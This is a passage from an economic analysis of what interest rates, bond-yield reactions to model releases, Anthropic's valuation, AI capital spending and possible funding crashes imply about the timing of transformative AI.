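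2. Someone who expects AI to make everybody much richer in ten years has less reason to save today and more reason to borrow.
3. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody in ten years has little reason to save either.
4. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so the real interest rate has to rise to attract them.

In the simplest model, economists write this as

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. ρ measures impatience, including the risk of not living to spend the money, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues set ρ to 1% and σ to 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries have. Growth of 30% a year, their threshold for transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%.

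They also found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real yields on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. But growth in those countries varied by only a few percentage points, so we can't infer from this data what would happen at 30% growth.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made the argument in a forum post, which pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly wrong. Rates rose only a little afterwards. In late 2025, ten-year US inflation-linked bonds yielded a little under 2%, and thirty-year bonds yielded about 2.5%.

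Comparing 2% with 31% makes this test look more conclusive than it is, because it contrasts no chance of an AI boom with certainty. The next table uses the same model to show what rates would be if investors thought an AI boom was possible but not certain. It assumes that growth either stays at 1% or jumps to 30% at the end of 2031, and that a bond's price is the average of its value in the two cases, weighted by their probabilities.

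| Probability of 30% growth from the end of 2031 | Ten-year real rate | Thirty-year real rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 16.5% | 26.2% |

Real interest rates near 2% are strong evidence that investors are far from confident of explosive growth by 2031. But rates can't be used to tell whether investors see a 5% chance or a 10% chance, because other causes move rates by far more than that difference would. The American ten-year real rate rose by about three percentage points between 2021 and 2025, mostly because central banks were fighting inflation. In the model, raising the probability of an AI boom from zero to about a third would have increased the rate by the same amount.

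### Reasons why rates might stay low anyway

Uncertainty about growth lowers interest rates because people save more when they might end up poor. This subtracts a term from the formula, equal to half the variance of growth when σ is 1. Expected growth of 10% would give a real rate of 11% if growth were certain, but only 3% if its standard deviation were 40 percentage points. AI that might make people rich or take their jobs could create this kind of uncertainty.

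The simple model also treats the whole population as one person. The economist Caleb Maresca instead models households that differ from one another, in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his main calibration, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) that this can happen when the gains go to households that own risky assets such as shares, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to become poorer.

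A year earlier, Maresca (2025) used a different model, in which households compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives. In that model, interest rates rose well before any breakthrough. Maresca has therefore found both effects, depending on what he assumed about who gains.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Chow and colleagues discuss an example in which AI creates goods that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for ageing. People might then value a dollar in 2040 as highly as a dollar now and keep saving for it. The same happens if people care only about how much they have compared with their neighbours. Neither exception applies to the risk of extinction, which should raise rates in all these models. But it is doubtful that people who fear extinction would stop saving, since many would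 plan in case they survive.

Investors could also be wrong. A trader who thinks interest rates are far too low can bet on a rise, but may have to wait years for others to agree and could run out of money first. Few professional investors have clients who would wait that long.

### What bond yields did when new models came out

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, Andrews and Farboodi studied how rates change in response to AI news. They measured yields on US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The simple model implies that yields should rise if investors think good AI news makes explosive economic growth or extinction more likely.

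Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The decline began before the release and was still present about six weeks later. Inflation-linked yields also fell, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the decline.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how the Metaculus forecast date for general AI had moved. Yields fell mostly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Around the others, yields changed less, and the changes were not statistically significant. The result held when they left out up to three releases and controlled for economic surprises and market volatility.

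Under the simple model, the average release would have lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. It would be strange for better AI to do either. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations for the fall in yields, such as that AI profits may go to wealthy people who save much of what they earn, or that investors may expect AI to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They also cite a study by Björkegren, which found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would fit an explanation based on who profits, since no single company can keep the gains from a free model.

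Thirty events are a small sample, and an effect this large is hard to believe if it lasts. Thirty permanent declines of 0.1 percentage points would add up to three percentage points, yet the ten-year Treasury yield was somewhat higher at the end of 2025 than when ChatGPT was released. Either other forces offset the declines or most of them faded after the six weeks.

The study is decent evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI. It also weakens the argument that low interest rates are a sign that transformative AI is far off. If news of faster progress lowers yields, rates could be low partly because investors take AI seriously.

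### What Anthropic's share price requires

Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share and was worth about $1.75 trillion at its first close. That valuation is hard to explain if investors expect AI to have only modest effects for decades.

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, worked backwards from such prices. He assumed that a company's sales grow at a steady rate for ten years while its cash margin, the share of revenue left after all costs including research and new equipment, rises from minus 10% to some mature level. After year ten, he assumed that cash flows grow by 2% a year for ever. He then solved for the year-ten revenue at which the present value of all these cash flows equals the company's price.

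Peterson published his paper a month before the listing and used the valuations from each company's latest completed funding round, $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. To justify those valuations with a 15% discount rate and a mature margin of 25%, the two companies would need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion in year ten. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, they would need $733 billion.

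The next table applies his formula to Anthropic's value at the first close, starting from its October run rate of $81 billion. It shows the revenue the company would need in 2036 and the yearly growth needed to reach it.

| Discount rate | Mature margin of 25% | Mature margin of 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $1.16 trillion (30% a year) | $0.70 trillion (24% a year) |
| 15% | $2.67 trillion (42% a year) | $1.60 trillion (35% a year) |

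The easiest of these targets doesn't need transformative AI. Amazon's revenue in 2025 was about $0.7 trillion. If Anthropic reached its reported forecast of about $195 billion for 2028, it could get there by growing 17% a year afterwards. Keeping 40% of that revenue would be much harder, since Amazon keeps far less and rivals have so far caught up with every advance. But a company can dominate a large, profitable software market without changing the economy as the industrial revolution did.

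The hardest target is more ambiguous. It requires revenue of $2.67 trillion, which is 9% of the $30 trillion that knowledge workers might earn. To earn that much, Anthropic would have to do about 9% of their work if AI sold for the full wage it replaced, and nearly all of it if AI sold for a tenth of that wage. The target also assumes that investors demand a 15% return, which is more typical of risky young firms than of a company this size.

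About three-quarters of the value in Peterson's main calculation comes from cash earned after year ten. A valuation that depends mostly on cash from the late 2030s and beyond is weak evidence about what will happen by the end of 2031. Peterson also points out that companies may earn money from sources other than selling access to models, such as drug royalties or stakes in other firms, so even the revenue targets don't show how much office work investors expect AI to do.

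A share price is an average over very different futures. A $1.75 trillion valuation of Anthropic could reflect a 10% chance that it will be worth $10 trillion and a 90% chance that it will be worth about $830 billion, or it could reflect certainty that Anthropic will be a good software business worth $1.75 trillion. We can't tell from the price alone which of these investors expect.

Share prices may be a worse guide than bonds. Chow and colleagues note that explosive growth would increase future profits but also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. They also note that the risk of extinction lowers the value of shares. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) suggests that prices could be high even if investors don't expect a boom, because people who fear that AI will take their income may buy AI shares as insurance and pay more than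 the expected profits justify. Chen wrote only the preface and had AI agents generate the rest of the paper, so this is best treated as an idea rather than a finding.

Relative prices might be more informative. According to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), investors who expected AGI would pay more for the chips and electricity it needs, and less for companies whose main asset is a well-trained workforce. If consultancies and suppliers to law firms lost value while chip makers soared, that would fit early AGI better than a general rise in share prices would, but it would also fit a narrower AI that was good at office work.

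### Spending from conviction and spending from fear

Companies are also investing their own money. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs model in which AI-related capital spending (on chips, buildings and power) is about $765 billion in 2026. Sarma and colleagues count such investment as a real signal because it "reflects informed bets by actors with skin in the game". Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Wachter and Wachter, who infer from the big technology companies' spending and industry forecasts that expected economic growth is high, though very uncertain.

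That inference depends on the assumption that companies spend because they expect the investment to pay off. They may also spend because they fear what will happen if they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $3 trillion technology company would lose half its value if a rival had much better AI. Spending $150 billion to prevent this is worthwhile if the loss is more than 10% likely, because 10% of $1.5 trillion is $150 billion. If the company could recover half of the money by renting out its data centres for ordinary computing, any probability above 5% would be enough.

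A search company has reason to spend heavily on AI if chatbots might take over search, whether or not transformative AI is coming. So enormous investment shows that executives think AI could decide which companies win, but it is consistent with a small chance of transformative AI and with almost any arrival date.

A company confident of transformative AI by 2030 would keep buying computing when its rivals cut back, and would sign contracts that would ruin it if AI came late. A company driven by fear of falling behind would mostly match its rivals. Amodei's refusal to buy a trillion dollars of computing a year for 2027 is closer to the second pattern, although he makes some of the boldest forecasts in the industry.

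For later years, Goldman projects that annual spending will grow about 16% a year, reaching about $1.6 trillion in 2031. That doesn't look like what companies would spend if they expected explosive AI progress soon. Goldman is forecasting companies' spending, not their beliefs, but on that path growth in computing would slow during the years when the boldest AI forecasts most depend on it.

### What a crash would reveal

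People who expect transformative AI to arrive late would take a collapse in AI share prices as confirmation. By the symmetry argument, they should do so only if they had taken the preceding boom as evidence against their view.

The two updates don't have to be equally large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crash within two years is 30% likely if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2031 and 45% likely if it doesn't. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of transformative AI by then should drop to about 14% after a crash, and rise to about 24% if two years pass without one. It would be inconsistent to treat a crash as decisive evidence and Anthropic's listing as no evidence at all.

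The usual reply is that crashes have many causes, and that most would be little evidence about AI. War or an export ban could cut off the supply of chips from Taiwan. Central banks could raise interest rates, which hurts companies whose profits lie far in the future. One weak company could default and frighten other companies' lenders. Anyone who knew that a crash had one of these causes should not change their estimate of AI's abilities.

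A crash can even follow from good news about the technology. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss of any company, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that it could train a strong model cheaply. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Lower demand would hurt Nvidia's shareholders, but cheaper training would bring capable AI closer.

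A crash would count heavily against imminent transformative AI if it happened because experienced users found that the models couldn't do the work, cancelled their contracts, and didn't return for later models. But someone who already knew about the cancellations would learn almost nothing more from the fall in share prices.

### Railways, telecoms and the difference from AI

Investors have lost fortunes on technologies that later changed the world. British railway shares fell by about two-thirds from their 1845 peak to 1850, while the length of line open to traffic more than doubled because the companies finished much of what they had started.

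In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. WorldCom and Global Crossing both went bankrupt in 2002, and most of the new fibre carried no traffic. The share of American adults online still rose from about half in 2000 to about two-thirds in 2005. Later companies got cheap capacity on networks that investors had overpaid for.

Wang and Chen draw the same lesson from the internet companies of that period. Many were worth far less than their price, even though the internet became central to the economy. They think AI in May 2026 was a real technological revolution with bubbles in parts of it, such as private AI developers and application companies with thin profits. They also cite research finding that an industry whose shares have risen very sharply is more likely to crash, but doesn't earn investors less on average.

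These cases are good evidence against the claim that an AI crash would prove the technology worthless. They are much weaker evidence that transformative AI would still arrive on time, for two reasons. First, railways and optical cable already worked when the shares fell, so only building and adoption remained, whereas AI that can do most human work doesn't exist yet and somebody has to pay for the research. The funding cuts of the 1970s and 1980s may be a closer precedent, since they hit research that hadn't yet succeeded. Second, railways and fibre lasted for decades, so their next owners didn't have to use them quickly, while AI chips become outdated within a few years.

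After a crash, nearly finished data centres would probably open under new owners, so computing capacity might keep growing for a year or two after investment stopped. Researchers from failed companies would look for other jobs, and surviving companies could hire them.

### How a shortage of money would slow AI down

A funding shortage would delay improvements in AI models, because AI companies that lose money depend on new funding and spend much of it on the compute that makes their models more capable. A company could avoid the delay only by paying for its compute out of revenue or by making progress without more of it.

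Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years. According to a Financial Times report that Peterson cites, OpenAI expects a free cash flow shortfall of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. The $122 billion that investors committed in March 2026 and the $30 billion the company was seeking in October would together cover a little over half of that.

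Peterson cites a Reuters figure, published before Anthropic's listing, of at least $518 billion in infrastructure obligations over about a decade. Anthropic must pay about 80% of that even if it doesn't use the capacity. Its total spending commitments were about $895 billion, according to its later prospectus.

Anthropic could survive for some time without new funding. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion in its listing. Together these are about three times the $70.7 billion in compute payments due in the following year, so it could make those payments even if it earned nothing. AI shares sold off in the autumn of 2026, the same season Anthropic listed, so falling share prices don't always mean that companies can't raise money.

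The last link, from compute to capability, is the hardest to measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon as their measure of capability. They start from two assumptions. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve only as fast as companies add compute for experiments. Since horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that

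future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, measured in doublings per year, the horizon does too.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, because models in one family share the same algorithms. The horizon rose with compute at a fairly similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

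They then used OpenAI's own 2025 forecast of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028. Even without a funding collapse, this slowdown would delay AI that completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate on the same tasks, the delay would be seven years. Harder goals are delayed more because more of the progress they require falls in the slower period.

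A funding freeze would slow the growth of compute much more than that plan does. The next table applies their rule to five more doublings of the time horizon, which would take AI from 16-hour tasks to tasks of about three working months. It starts from the seven-month doubling time that held from 2019 to 2025 and counts from the end of November 2026. In the last row, spending stops rising, and compute grows only because each dollar is assumed to buy 40% more every year.

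| Growth in compute | Time per doubling | Five doublings reached in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As before | 7 months | October 2029 |
| Three-quarters as fast | 9 months | October 2030 |
| Half as fast | 14 months | September 2032 |
| Spending frozen | about 25 months | early 2037 |

If compute grows half as fast, a milestone that would have come well before the end of 2031 comes after it. This sensitivity to compute growth matters more than the exact dates, because recent models have improved faster than the seven-month trend.

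The assumption that only compute limits progress looks weaker than it did when the paper appeared. It rules out AI speeding up research by improving algorithms without more computing power. METR has since attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI assistance, not to extra training compute. If that continues, a shortage of money would delay progress less than the table indicates, though it would still cause some delay because AI systems doing research also need compute.

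This effect is separate from any evidence a crash provides about the technology. Someone who gives transformative AI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 would learn nothing about the technology from a crash caused only by rising interest rates. But if a funding freeze would delay AI past 2031 in half of the cases where it would otherwise have arrived in time, their estimate should fall to 10%. That is a larger drop than the crash in the earlier example justified as evidence about what AI can do.

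### Who could continue without investors

A freeze on that scale is unlikely, because some developers don't depend on outside money. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each made more than $50 billion in profit in 2025, mostly from advertising, software, shopping and cloud computing. Google and Meta train their own large models and could use their profits to keep doing so even if other developers couldn't raise money, though their shareholders might object.

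A forum discussion, *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, includes a rough estimate of how much computing capacity AI companies could sustain from revenue. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs $40–50 billion to build and equip, or $10–15 billion a year to rent. OpenAI and Anthropic might each reach $100 billion in revenue just from more people adopting AI about as capable as today's, and each could then afford about 5 gigawatts. Google and Meta could pay for as much from their other businesses. But on the existing trend, a company would need 5 gigawatts for a single training system by 2028, plus more to serve its customers. On this estimate, developers who had to fund themselves from revenue would slow down but not stop.

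Anthropic is much closer to that position than OpenAI is. Its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, and its run rate was $81 billion in October. It could probably pay for its present computing capacity out of sales, but not for the additional capacity it has committed to.

If funding collapsed, OpenAI would have to shrink. Peterson estimates that the capacity OpenAI plans to have by the end of 2028, about 9.6 gigawatts, could support roughly $100 billion in annualised revenue if each gigawatt earns what it did in 2025. At $10–15 billion a gigawatt, that capacity would cost $96–145 billion a year. Revenue would at best just cover the computing bill, leaving almost nothing for staff and other expenses.

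Even the profitable companies have money at risk in the unprofitable ones. Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and sell it cloud computing, and Microsoft is in a similar position with OpenAI. If those customers failed, the cloud companies would lose sales just as investors were asking them to cut back. They would also have much more spare computing capacity, which Google could use to train its own models.
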